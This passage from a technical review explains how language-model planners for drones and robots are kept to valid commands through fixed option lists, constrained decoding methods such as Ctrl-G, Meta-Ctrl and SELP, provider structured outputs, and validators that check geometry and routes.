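If the list is out of date, the planner may choose a waypoint that the operator has just deleted or a frontier that the robot has already explored. Chae and colleagues check a queued command again before it runs, in case the restrictions changed while it waited.

An up-to-date label can also refer to an unsuitable place. *Skill-Nav* (2025) divides the ground into numbered squares, 2 m on each side, and GPT-4 directs a four-legged robot by choosing square numbers. Each number refers to the centre of its square, which may be inside a high obstacle.

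Long lists also cause trouble when the choices aren't frontiers. In *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests software agents on earth science, giving an agent 170 tools instead of six lowered its main score by 9.8 points and used 19% more tokens. The score didn't fall steadily as the list grew, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The extra tools offered similar analyses with different assumptions, and the agent mixed up their results. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method chose less accurately when the number of tools doubled from about 4,000 to 8,000.

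Most robots have far fewer skills than that, and designers can shorten the list further by showing the model only the entries that seem relevant. But a filter can leave out the right entry. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes how similar entries in a large library crowd the correct tool out of nearest-match search results.

### When the right option is missing

All three methods pick an entry even when nothing on the list is suitable, because one entry always scores highest. To prevent this, the designers have to add a way to decline, and the model has to use it.

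Models often choose an option when none is right, even if they have been told to abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was right, and that a wrong choice would lose a point. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this, because the models also chose wrong options on questions they had consistently answered correctly before. On those questions, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time when told only about the penalty, and 9% when also told that there might be no valid option.

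An explicit "none of the above" option helps most when the other options are obviously wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists of unrelated choices. When the wrong choices were plausible, the rate was 79% to 88% for one set of questions and only 7% to 37% for another, which was based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The tests used text questions, but a robot's list is probably closer to the lists of plausible wrong choices, since waypoints on the same farm have a lot in common.

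*Robots That Ask For Help* adds "an option not listed here" to the choices and uses the model's probabilities to decide which options are plausible. If exactly one option is plausible, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person.

### What happens to goto(WP9)

In the survey-drone example, the planner should have sent the drone to WP4, the waypoint beside the barn, but it wrote `goto(WP9)` instead of `goto(WP4)`. An exact lookup finds no WP9 and rejects the command.

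With scoring or ranking, WP9 is never a candidate. The model will very likely choose WP4 if the list describes it as "beside the barn", but if the list contains only the labels WP1 to WP6, the model has to guess, and five of the six labels are wrong.

Nearest-match translation is the most dangerous method here. "WP9" differs from each registered label by one character, so all six are probably similar enough to pass a threshold like Dobby's, and the choice among them may be close to random. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owned over 15% of a company, where one answer gave a 20% stake and the other 5%. On average, the models matched the question to the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even an embedding model that handled numbers perfectly might choose WP6 because 6 is the closest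 number to 9, although WP6 has nothing to do with the barn.

Later checks would not catch the error, because the matching would have turned an invalid instruction into a valid but wrong one. The same can happen with a nonsensical request. If someone jokingly tells the drone to land on the moon and the planner writes "land on the moon", the nearest permitted action is `land()`, and the drone lands where it is. Nearest matching is safer for descriptive names, where "cowshed" might reasonably become "barn", than for numbered labels, which should match exactly or be rejected.

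### What a fixed list gives up

A planner with a fixed list can't do anything its designers left out. Ahn and colleagues say the main bottleneck in SayCan is the range and quality of its skills. Adding skills to the list was easy. After Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the skills often failed.

Generated code is more flexible. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing programs for seven simulated robot tasks, using either ready-made high-level functions or the basic ones that human programmers work with. Success rose steadily as the functions became more high-level, because the models had less to work out. But the high-level functions also ruled out some useful programs, such as ones that try another way of finding an object when the first fails. When models using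 basic functions could see the results of their code and revise it, they did better than models that had high-level functions but only one attempt. They could also match models that had both high-level functions and feedback. Revising after a failure may not work for a drone in flight, though, because a failed first attempt could crash it.

Letting the model output any coordinates means it can send a robot or drone to unregistered places, such as a patch of flooding at the edge of a field, but this also allows the errors that labels prevent. In *MMP-A* (2026), a model proposes waypoints from a text description of a map, and ordinary code deletes any that are inside obstacles. The rest can still be in the wrong place, so a later stage uses images to check and improve them.

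A grid of numbered squares lets the planner choose any part of the area inside the geofence without writing coordinates, but smaller squares make the list longer. The survey drone's geofence encloses about 31,400 square metres, so the planner would have about 80 choices with squares 20 m wide and almost 7,900 with squares 2 m wide. A more practical compromise is to let the planner write a registered label with a distance and direction, such as 20 m north of WP4, and have ordinary code calculate the position. The planner can then reach unregistered places, but it can again write any distance and direction, so the result needs checking against the geofence.

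## Blocking invalid text while the model is writing

A planner can write the waypoint `WP9` even when its prompt lists only `WP1` to `WP6`. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and blocks the rest. The planner can then write a plan with several steps and values in which every waypoint exists.

### How the mask works

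Designers start with a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output. Part of the survey drone's grammar might look like this, with vertical bars between the alternatives:

```
step   → takeoff(height) | goto(target) | land()
target → WP1 | WP2 | WP3 | WP4 | WP5 | WP6
height → 5 | 6 | 7 | ... | 30
```

The software goes through the same cycle for every token:

1. A parser, a program that reads text according to a grammar, keeps track of how far the plan has got. After `goto(WP`, its state is "partway through a target".
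2. From that state, the parser lists every token that could come next in some legal plan. Here these are the digits 1 to 6.
3. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is called renormalisation.
5. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and updates the parser's state.

In symbols, x is the text so far, p(t | x) is the model's probability for token t, and C(x) is the set of legal next tokens. A token t belongs to C(x) if at least one legal output begins with x followed by t. For those tokens, the masked probability is

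q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(u | x), with the sum over every u in C(x)

and for all other tokens it is zero.

A model's tokens don't always match the words of the grammar. The model might write `survey` as `sur` and `vey`, so after `sur` the parser doesn't yet have a complete skill name. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how masking software handles this. The software keeps a second record, the lexer state, which tracks progress within a word and so shows which words are still possible.

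The grammar can change with every request. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, tested this on a task where a model reads a name in a text and picks the matching entry from a catalogue. LLaMA-33B picked the right entry 54.1% of the time without a grammar, 68.2% with a grammar that allowed any entry in the catalogue, and 80.3% with one that allowed only the candidates for that name. The last grammar also made the model repeat the surrounding sentence, which may explain part of the gain. The result is a reason to rebuild a drone's grammar from the current register before each request.

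Masking takes little time when the grammar is small. In the same study, it added 1 millisecond per token for the catalogue task, while the model took 87. A grammar with 2.7 million names added 69 milliseconds per token, but few robots have a register near that size.

### How a visible error becomes a hidden one

Suppose that after `goto(WP` the model gives `9` a probability of 0.6, `4` a probability of 0.3 and `2` a probability of 0.1. The register has no WP9, so the mask sets that probability to zero. The other two add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.75 for WP4 and 0.25 for WP2.

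The operator wanted the barn, which is next to WP4. Without the mask, the planner names the right waypoint 30% of the time, a nonexistent one 60% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. With the mask, it is right 75% of the time and wrong 25% of the time. The mask more than doubles the chance of both a correct order and a valid but wrong one. A validator would have rejected WP9 because it is not in the register, but it would accept WP2, which is a real waypoint but the wrong one.

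Rejecting WP9 and sampling again until the model names a registered waypoint would give the same 75% and 25%. But the system can respond to a rejection, for instance by asking the operator. With a mask, it can do this only if the software records how much probability the mask removed.

Without that record, the new probabilities can be misleading. If the operator had asked for WP9 by name, the model might have assigned probabilities of 0.96 to 9, 0.03 to 4 and 0.01 to 2. The mask would again produce 0.75 for 4 and 0.25 for 2, and the drone would fly to a place the operator never mentioned.

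### A legal way to refuse

The grammar therefore needs an output that means "none of these". Several of the grammars by Geng and colleagues have one, such as a symbol for a name that matches no entry. The survey drone's grammar could include a step like `ask_operator(question)`.

The model can ask only before it has written `goto(WP`, because after that only the six digits are allowed. Designers can move the decision earlier, for example by requiring the model to state whether the requested place is on the list before it starts a `goto`.

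A model can also choose a refusal too readily. Geng and colleagues found that when a grammar allowed an empty answer, LLaMA-13B always ranked it highest. The cause is the same bias towards short texts that affects the scoring of skill descriptions. Vicuna-13B, a related model trained to follow instructions, did so 54% of the time. The researchers fixed this by adjusting each output's score for its length. The problem affects software that compares complete outputs, where a one-word refusal would have the same advantage over a long flight plan.

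### Legal at each step, unlikely as a whole

A mask distorts the output because it checks only whether a legal ending exists, not how likely the model is to write that ending.

Özgü and colleagues show the effect with a tiny grammar. The legal outputs are strings of five digits, each 0 or 1, but a string that starts with 0 has to be 00000. The 17 legal strings are therefore 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model gives every string the same probability, each legal string should have a probability of 1/17. But both 0 and 1 are legal first digits, so the mask leaves them at ½ each. Once the model writes 0, the mask forces every later digit to be 0, so the model produces 00000 half the time.

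A faithful method would preserve the original model's relative odds between any two legal outputs, which is the goal of *AdapTrack* (2025). In the example, all 17 strings should be equally likely, but masking makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as each of the others.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) gives an example from ordinary text in which a sentence had to end with "in the park". Masking produced a fragment about a silhouette and something "heavily secured", with "in the park" stuck on the end. The mask had let the model write almost anything until the required words were due. A robot's plan can go wrong in the same way if the model writes several plausible steps and the mask then forces an ending that doesn't fit them.

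Their own method, Ctrl-G, multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the finished output will be legal:

new weight of t = p(t | x) × p(legal ending | x, t)

This corrects the digit example. After a 0, the chance of a legal ending is 1/16, and after a 1, a legal ending is certain. The weights are ½ × 1/16 = 1/32 and ½ × 1 = 16/32, which renormalise to 1/17 and 16/17.

Weighting each token by the chance of a legal ending can also help a planner refuse. Suppose the operator asks for WP9, which is not a legal waypoint, and the model gives `goto` a probability of 0.8 and `ask_operator` 0.2. If the model writes `goto`, it will almost certainly continue with `WP9`, so the chance of a legal ending is only 0.05. After `ask_operator`, the chance is 0.9. The weights are therefore 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which renormalise to about 0.18 for `goto` and 0.82 for `ask_operator`.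 A mask would have left the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2, since both tokens are legal.

Computing the exact chance of a legal ending would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. Ctrl-G instead estimates it using a finite automaton and a hidden Markov model. The automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, tracks which requirements the text has met. The Markov model, a much simpler statistical model trained on the language model's output, approximates the language model. The estimate takes time proportional to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states in the Markov model. An inaccurate estimate can lower the quality of the text, but the text will still be legal because any token that leaves no legal ending gets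 a weight of zero.

Some corrections need less computation. Özgü and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, recorded which were legal, and trained a small model to predict legality from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. Averaged across grammars, the corrected output was four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than masked output, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested the method on logical formulas and database queries, not on robot plans. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes keeping the mask on during training and rewarding the model for complete outputs.

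### Meta-Ctrl: checking tokens and actions separately

A grammar can ensure that a plan is well formed but still allow one in which the robot places a cup it never picked up. To prevent errors like this, the software also has to track the robot's location, what it is holding and which doors are open. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends Ctrl-G to do this.

Using one automaton to track both the text and the household is impractical because it would need a separate state for every combination of a position in the text and a condition of the household. For a typical task in the VirtualHome simulator, it would have 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory.

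Meta-Ctrl uses two automata. One reads tokens and checks the syntax, including the brackets, the action names and the number of objects. The other reads only completed actions, such as `OPEN(dishwasher)`, checks their preconditions, and allows the plan to end only when the goals hold. With this split, their state counts add instead of multiplying, which reduces the total to 57,000 states and the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

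For each possible next token, the software estimates the chance that the whole plan will satisfy both sets of rules. With x as the text including that token, it adds up the following product over every action a that the model might be writing:

p(a | x) × p(syntax holds | x, a) × p(preconditions and goals hold | actions so far, a)

The separation is exact because the grammar allows only one way to write each action. Once the software knows the actions, the wording adds no information about preconditions.

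One task was to put dishes in a dishwasher. On its own, the language model picked up a mug and tried to put it into the closed machine. With Meta-Ctrl, the plan began with `OPEN(dishwasher)`, and every later step was possible.

Meta-Ctrl hardly slows generation. Each token took 20.6 milliseconds with it and 20.9 without it, although building the automata took about three seconds per task.

### What the guarantee achieved on household tasks

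Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 household tasks from the WAH-NL benchmark. On its own, the model completed none of the tasks, and 1% of its plans were executable. Enforcing the syntax changed neither figure, because most of the output was already well formed. When preconditions and goals were enforced as well, 100% of the plans were executable and 47% succeeded.

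The researchers also examined why plans from ProgPrompt, an earlier prompting method, failed under the same rules. Of 100 plans, 60 failed when the robot tried to grab something, 21 when it tried to put something into a container and 10 when it tried to put something back. A syntax mask allows all of these steps, which typically failed because the robot's hands were full, the object was somewhere else or the container was closed.

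The other 53 Meta-Ctrl plans ran to the end without completing the task, even though the automaton is meant to let a plan stop only when its goals hold. This guarantee covers only the goals and effects that the designers wrote into the automaton, which can differ from what the simulator scores. The benchmark also supplied the goals in machine-readable form, whereas a drone operator's spoken instruction would have to be translated into goals first. If the translation were mistaken, the automaton would enforce the wrong goals.

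Results on the Embodied Agent Interface, the benchmark Li and colleagues used to classify planning errors, show more clearly what each part of the method contributes. The figures below are percentages of tasks in the benchmark's two simulators, and all except those for the search are for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | VirtualHome, executable | VirtualHome, successful | BEHAVIOR, executable | BEHAVIOR, successful |
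|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 23.6 | 21.3 | 16 | 10 |
| Mask for syntax only | 97.3 | 1.4 | 20 | 12 |
| Mask for syntax, preconditions and goals | 87.5 | 81.7 | 85 | 33 |
| Meta-Ctrl | 97.7 | 90.4 | 89 | 34 |
| Search of the same automaton, no language model | 93.1 | 83.8 | 77 | 31 |

With the syntax mask, nearly every VirtualHome plan ran without error but achieved nothing, because the model took the shortest legal way to finish. In a related test, where the model lists subgoals instead of actions, the task was to turn on a light. With the mask, the model wrote only that the character should be next to the light, which was already true.

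The search without a language model succeeded on 83.8% of VirtualHome tasks, so the rules account for most of the improvement. The language model adds some common sense about which objects to use and in what order. It doesn't always help, since the search alone succeeded 52% of the time at listing subgoals in BEHAVIOR, compared with 36% for Meta-Ctrl.

On BEHAVIOR action plans, Meta-Ctrl removed most of the errors that stop a plan from running, but many of the repaired plans still failed to reach the goal. Without constraints, 16% of plans were executable and 10% succeeded, so 6% of all plans ran but failed. With Meta-Ctrl, 55% ran but failed. For a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of executable plans from 51% to 90%, while the success rate stayed at 40%.

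The difference between the simulators comes largely from what the prompts contain. VirtualHome's prompts list each object's properties, such as whether it opens or has a plug, and the software can read 82% of the necessary preconditions from them, compared with 24% for BEHAVIOR. The researchers filled the gap with a published catalogue of objects and five general rules, but the resulting automaton rejected 17 of the benchmark's 100 reference plans. One rule, for example, treats buckets and baskets as having no lid, but some reference plans open them. When the automaton finds no legal plan, Meta-Ctrl enforces only syntax.

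### Newer models and a real robot

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also applied Meta-Ctrl to two models from 2025 without retraining anything. On VirtualHome, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 50.8% to 90.7% and that of Gemma-3-12B from 47.5% to 89.4%. A version of Meta-Ctrl that skips training gave Llama 3 8B the same scores as Qwen3-8B, 90.7% successful and 97.7% executable. The models had very different scores without constraints, so the matching scores are further evidence that the rules determine most of the result.

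Constraints help weak models most. Meta-Ctrl raised the VirtualHome success rate of Llama 3 8B by 69 percentage points, but raised that of gpt-oss-20B, which started much higher, by only 12. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern for program code, where well-chosen constraints helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion.

The researchers also tested seven recent Claude and GPT models without constraints. On VirtualHome, only Claude Opus 4.8 came close to Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl, succeeding on 87.9% of tasks, while the other six succeeded on 70.8% to 77.7%. On BEHAVIOR, all seven succeeded far more often than Llama with Meta-Ctrl. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama both produced executable plans 89% of the time, but Sonnet succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 34% for Llama.

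The researchers also tried three tasks on a real robot arm, 20 times each. All 60 plans with Meta-Ctrl were valid, and the arm completed 51 of them. The other nine failed when the robot misjudged the scene or lost its grip. Without constraints, Llama 3 8B produced 3 valid plans in 60 attempts.

On a real robot, the automaton's starting state is based on camera images. If the vision software mistakes a closed drawer for an open one, the automaton will allow a plan that reaches into the closed drawer. Finite automata also can't do general arithmetic with continuous quantities, so a rule about remaining battery charge or the exact distance to a geofence would need a different kind of check.

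### Rules about order and time

Operators may also have rules about the order of events, such as "don't visit the black room before the orange room". Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *SELP*, enforce such rules while the model writes. They express them in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In that notation the rule is

¬black U orange

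where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot stays out of the black room until it has visited the orange one.

SELP turns the rules into an automaton and uses it to check each step the model proposes. In the paper's example, the drone has to visit landmark B before landmark A. The model gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, and proposes A. No continuation from the resulting state can satisfy the rules, so the software sets A's probability to zero and renormalises. B now has 0.76 and D 0.16, and the model chooses again.

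A language model produces the rules by translating the operator's sentences into logic. The mask would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. To reduce mistakes, SELP rewords each command 20 times and translates each version 10 times. It then groups the formulas that mean the same thing and uses the largest group. On the drone commands, this raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0%.

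Wu and colleagues tested SELP on a simulated drone in a twelve-room building and on a simulated robot arm that sorts blocks. They counted a plan as safe if it completed the task and obeyed all the rules. The planner was Llama 2 7B, which they had trained on tens of thousands of good plans.

| Method | Drone, safe plans (%) | Robot arm, safe plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SELP | 95.2 | 93.6 |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8 | 69.6 |
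| SELP without training on plans | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4, prompted with examples | 37.6 | 30.8 |

Constrained decoding and training each made a large difference. An earlier system checks GPT-4's steps against the same kind of logic and prompts it again after a violation. It produced safe drone plans 84.4% of the time and took 28.1 seconds per plan, compared with 6.4 seconds for SELP. The two systems use different language models, so constrained decoding is only part of the reason for the gap.

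Linear temporal logic can specify the order of events but can't directly express a deadline such as "reach a charger within 60 time steps". *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) uses a logic that can express deadlines. Its method works with models that choose directly from a short list of movements. For each movement, software simulates what would happen if the robot made it and then did nothing but try to meet the deadline. The software removes any movement after which the robot would arrive too late and otherwise changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, which amounts to masking and renormalising.

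Checking only the next step would not be enough, because the robot could keep moving away from the charger without breaking a rule until it had too little time left to return. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves exactly as the simulation predicts, so it does not hold for a drone in gusty wind.

### Room to reason before the plan

A strict format can prevent a model from working through a problem before it answers. Omelchenko and Strukov (2025), in *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs on the correctness of agent action*, tested this with ten small open models in Minigrid, a simulated grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door. They compared unconstrained writing, a grammar that allowed only a plan of one to seven actions, and a grammar that also allowed a text field for reasoning before the plan.

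The grammars made every plan well formed. Without them, two of the models produced malformed plans more than half the time. The researchers scored accuracy as the share of steps that matched a reference plan before the first difference, so a three-step plan with a mistake in the last step scored two thirds.

Grammars improved accuracy relative to free writing by 151% for Llama 3.2 3B and 70% for DeepSeek-R1 8B, averaged over the three environments. They made almost no difference to the best models. The reasoning field markedly improved the performance of DeepSeek-R1 8B, which was trained to reason at length, in one environment.

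Some of the gain came from stopping models that wrote too much. Both DeepSeek-R1 models failed completely at the hardest task with free writing, because they were still reasoning when they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-4B reasoned despite an instruction not to, and took 17 to 25 times as long with free writing as with a grammar. A higher token limit would probably have narrowed the gap in accuracy, but a robot may need its next order before the model finishes writing.

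### What model providers enforce

To apply a mask, software needs the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. In 2023, Geng and colleagues couldn't use their method with OpenAI's models because the company didn't provide access to all these probabilities. Providers now offer constrained output themselves. The developer sends a schema with the request, and the provider makes the response follow it.

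Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees field types and the presence of required fields through constrained decoding. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, its version also prevents a model from inventing a value for a field with a fixed list of options, so a schema that lists waypoints WP1 to WP6 would rule out WP9. The response can still break the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit partway through. OpenAI also warns that the first request with a new schema can take longer, which matters if the list of waypoints changes during a flight.

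Support for numerical limits varies by provider. A developer might write a schema that sets a minimum height of 5 m and a maximum of 30 m. Most of Anthropic's software libraries remove such limits before sending the schema, then validate the response. The Java library rejects the schema instead. AWS, which hosts models from several companies, lists minimum and maximum values as unsupported, and so does Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. A comparison by dottxt, which sells a competing product, lists OpenAI and Google's Gemini as supporting both limits. A developer who assumes that every provider enforces the maximum could receive a correctly formatted command to fly at 200 m.

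Where numerical limits aren't supported, a schema can still express some of them with fixed lists of numbers or text patterns. AWS supports both. A list could restrict the height to 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, while the pattern `^([5-9]|[12][0-9]|30)$` matches exactly the whole numbers from 5 to 30. With a pattern, the model writes the height as text, and the developer's code converts it to a number.

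Polygons are harder to constrain. AWS allows a schema to require at least one item in a list but not to set a higher minimum, so a list of corners could contain only two. Even a schema language with every numerical limit cannot require that the sides of a polygon don't cross or that each corner lies within 100 m of the take-off point. These rules involve calculations with several numbers at once, so the developer's own code has to apply them after the model finishes writing.

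## Checking a finished plan before accepting it

The code that applies such rules is a validator, ordinary software that reads a finished plan and either accepts or rejects it. It always gives the same result for the same plan in the same circumstances. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) specifies that a validator must never approve a plan that violates the requirement it checks, however unreliable the language model is. The paper distinguishes validators from filters, which change an action as the machine carries it out, and from runtime monitors, which hand control to a fallback when the machine comes close to a violation. A validator runs earlier, before the machine acts on the plan.

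### Seven checks in order

The later checks depend on the earlier ones. Code can't calculate the area of a field, for instance, if one of the corners is a word. For the survey drone, the checks might run in this order:

| Check | Example of what it rejects |
|---|---|
| 1. Parsing | `{"skill": "goto", "target": "WP4"`, which has no closing bracket |
| 2. Types | `height="high"` |
| 3. Registered names | `goto(WP9)`, when the register ends at WP6 |
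| 4. Numeric ranges | `height=200`, when the limit is 30 m |
| 5. Geometry | A region whose sides cross |
| 6. Conflicts between fields | A plan that crosses `barn_field` and also lists it as an area to avoid |
| 7. Conflicts with rules in force | A survey of `barn_field` while the operator has closed it for spraying |

Some validators stop at the first fault, but the one in *SPIN* (2026), a planner for industrial tasks, keeps checking and returns a list of faults. A list is more useful if the model is going to try again.

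A plan can parse without error and still contain bad values. According to Python's documentation, the language's built-in JSON reader accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), although the JSON standard forbids it. If a field appears twice, the reader silently keeps the last value, so `{"height": 20, "height": 200}` becomes a height of 200. A range check would catch the 200, but it might not catch `NaN`, because every comparison of size with `NaN` is false. A validator that rejects heights below 5 or above 30 will therefore let `NaN` through, while one that accepts a height only if it is at least 5 and at most 30 will reject it.

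Type checks can be lenient too. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a schema, by default converts values to the expected type where it can and ignores fields it doesn't recognise. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) used Pydantic in this mode to test nine language models. Converting the text "20" to the number 20 is harmless, but ignoring an unknown field is dangerous if the field contains a restriction. For example, if the schema has an optional field called `avoid` and the model writes `avoid_zones` instead, Pydantic discards the restriction and accepts the rest of the plan. Designers can prevent this by setting Pydantic to reject unknown fields.

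### Checking a polygon

Suppose the operator wants to survey a rectangular field 40 m wide and 30 m deep, with one corner at the take-off point. The model lists the corners as (0,0), (40,30), (40,0) and (0,30). These are the right corners in the wrong order, so the boundary crosses itself, as in the survey drone's bow tie, and only the geometry checks can find the fault.

**Closure.** A polygon's outline has to end where it began. GeoJSON, a common format for map data, requires the list of positions to end with a copy of the first (Butler, 2016, *RFC 7946*), so a triangle takes four positions. The list above doesn't return to (0,0), so a strict GeoJSON validator would reject it, while other software joins the last corner to the first automatically. The prompt, validator and controller all need to use the same convention.

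A plan also needs to give coordinates in the expected order. GeoJSON puts longitude before latitude, but people often say latitude first. A range check catches some swaps, because no latitude is greater than 90 degrees. It can't catch a swap near Abuja, at about 9.1° north and 7.5° east, where exchanging the numbers gives a valid position some 250 km away. Checking that the position is inside the geofence would catch it.

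A polygon needs at least three different corners. Counting the entries in its list of corners isn't enough, because (0,0), (40,0), (0,0) has three entries but describes a line.

**Crossing sides.** To find out whether two sides cross, the validator can calculate which side of a line a point is on. For a line from P to Q and a point R, it computes

d(P, Q, R) = (x_Q − x_P)(y_R − y_P) − (y_Q − y_P)(x_R − x_P)

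The result is positive if R is to the left of the line and negative if R is to the right. Two sides cross if the endpoints of each are on opposite sides of the line through the other.

In the example, one side of the polygon runs from (0,0) to (40,30), and another from (40,0) to (0,30). Relative to the first side, d is 40 × 0 − 30 × 40 = −1,200 for the point (40,0) and 40 × 30 − 30 × 0 = 1,200 for (0,30). The signs differ, and they also differ when d is calculated for the ends of the first side relative to the second, so the sides cross, at (20,15). The validator only has to compare sides that don't share a corner. A polygon with four sides has two such pairs, and one with 100 sides has 4,850, which a computer can check almost instantly.

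**Area.** The usual formula for a polygon's area adds up one term for each side:

signed area = ½ Σ (xᵢ yᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁ yᵢ)

The terms here are 0, −1,200, 1,200 and 0, so the signed area is zero, although the intended rectangle covers 1,200 square metres. PostGIS's *Validity*, part of a tutorial for a map database, explains that the formula requires the inside of the shape to be always on the same side of the outline. In a bow tie, the inside is on the left for one triangle and on the right for the other, so one area counts as positive and the other as negative. Here each triangle covers 300 square metres, so the two areas cancel out.

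A zero area shows that a polygon is invalid, but most polygons with crossing sides have a nonzero area. The corners (0,0), (40,30), (40,0) and (0,10), joined in that order, form two triangles of 450 and 50 square metres. The formula gives 400 square metres, which looks reasonable, so the validator still has to test for crossing sides. Limits on area can help catch other mistakes, such as the model treating feet as metres, which makes the area almost 11 times too large.

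Existing software can do much of this checking. *Geometry Validity*, in the documentation for GDAL, a widely used library for map data, includes the example of a bow tie made from the corners of a square. The software reports that the outline crosses itself and where. It also offers two repair methods, both of which turn the bow tie into two separate triangles that cover half the square. For the survey, either method would produce a valid region of 600 square metres, and the drone would miss half the field without triggering another error.

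Standards also differ on whether some shapes are valid. According to GDAL, the map company Esri's rules allow a polygon whose outline touches itself at one point, but the more common OGC rules forbid it. A validator therefore has to apply the rules of the software that will use the polygon.

**Containment.** The survey drone's geofence is a circle, so if every corner of a region is inside it, the whole region is. If a fence instead bends inwards around a farmhouse, two corners can be inside the fence on either side of the house while the line between them passes over it. The validator then also has to check that no side of the region crosses the fence. A region can surround a no-fly zone in the middle of the field without any of its sides crossing the zone's boundary, so the validator also has to check that no such zone lies inside the region.

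### Checking the route between waypoints

The same problem affects routes, because a drone has to fly between the waypoints as well as reach them. Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning*, describe FRAMe, a system in which a language model plans routes for electric air taxis. The operator supplies a map with no-fly zones and a preference, such as keeping as far from the zones as possible. Ordinary code then checks three things:

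- Every waypoint is inside the permitted airspace.
- The route connects the right origin and destination.
- No leg of the route passes through a no-fly zone.

The airspace in the published examples is a rectangle, so checking the waypoints is enough to keep the whole route inside it, but avoiding the no-fly zones requires checking every leg. In one example, o4-mini had to minimise the distance across an area with four zones. It placed a single waypoint about a kilometre south of one zone's bottom-left corner, and its output stated that this kept the route clear. A check on waypoints alone would have accepted the route because they were all outside the zones, but the next leg headed slightly north and cut through the bottom of the zone the waypoint was meant to avoid.

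Tabrizian and colleagues tested four models on invented no-fly zones around Dallas and Fort Worth. On their own, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 produced valid routes 79.6% to 84.4% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 37.3% of the time. The full system, which adds reviewed routes from earlier runs to the prompt, raised the rates to 88.9–93.8% for the first three and 55.6% for GPT-5.4.

These figures measure how often the planner writes a valid route, not how many bad routes a validator would miss, because FRAMe's published algorithm records the validator's result and returns the route even if it failed. If the software withheld every failed route, the operator would get no route at least 6% of the time, but would never receive one known to cross a no-fly zone.

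A*, a conventional route-finding algorithm, produced a valid route every time. But it did not account for the operator's preferences, and its routes passed within 1.9 km of a no-fly zone on average, while the models' valid routes stayed 3.6 to 5.3 km away. A language model can therefore be useful if other software checks the geometry of its routes. The three checks cover only fixed zones, so a route can pass them all and still be too long for the battery or cross the path of another aircraft.

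*CoTAMP* (2026) describes a similar division for two four-legged robots that move boxes. The validator first checks the plan's structure, including that it has no circular dependencies between steps. It then places the robots and boxes in a model of the scene at the start and end of every step, and checks that all four feet of each robot have support and that nothing collides. A robot could still hit something in the middle of a step, so a later stage checks the movement itself.

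### Checking against an incomplete map

A validator can only check a route for obstacles on its map. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for a wheeled robot that works outdoors with a partial map. The operator's request could be as vague as "Communications are down, why?", and GPT-4 had to work out that the robot should inspect the radio towers. The map is a network of named regions, and a link between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other.

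SPINE's validator applies up to three checks to each step, depending on the skill:

- **Syntax.** The skill has to exist, and its values have to be of the right type.
- **Reachability.** For a skill such as `goto`, the current map has to contain a chain of links from the robot to the named region. If it doesn't, the validator tells GPT-4 which regions are out of reach and suggests where to explore, based on the nearest region the robot can reach.
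- **Exploration.** Some skills send the robot beyond the map, for instance to a pair of coordinates. No list of links exists for unmapped ground, so the software looks for a clear path bit by bit as the robot moves and its sensors extend the map. It stops at the goal or when an obstacle blocks the way.

Syntax and reachability are checks on the finished plan. Exploration can't be, because the necessary information doesn't exist until the robot gets there.

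Ravichandran and colleagues tested the validator by deleting random parts of the map and running the same mission with and without validation, averaging over four trials. The more of the map they deleted, the more validation helped. GPT-4 tended to invent links between regions and places to explore, and without validation the robot tried to act on them.

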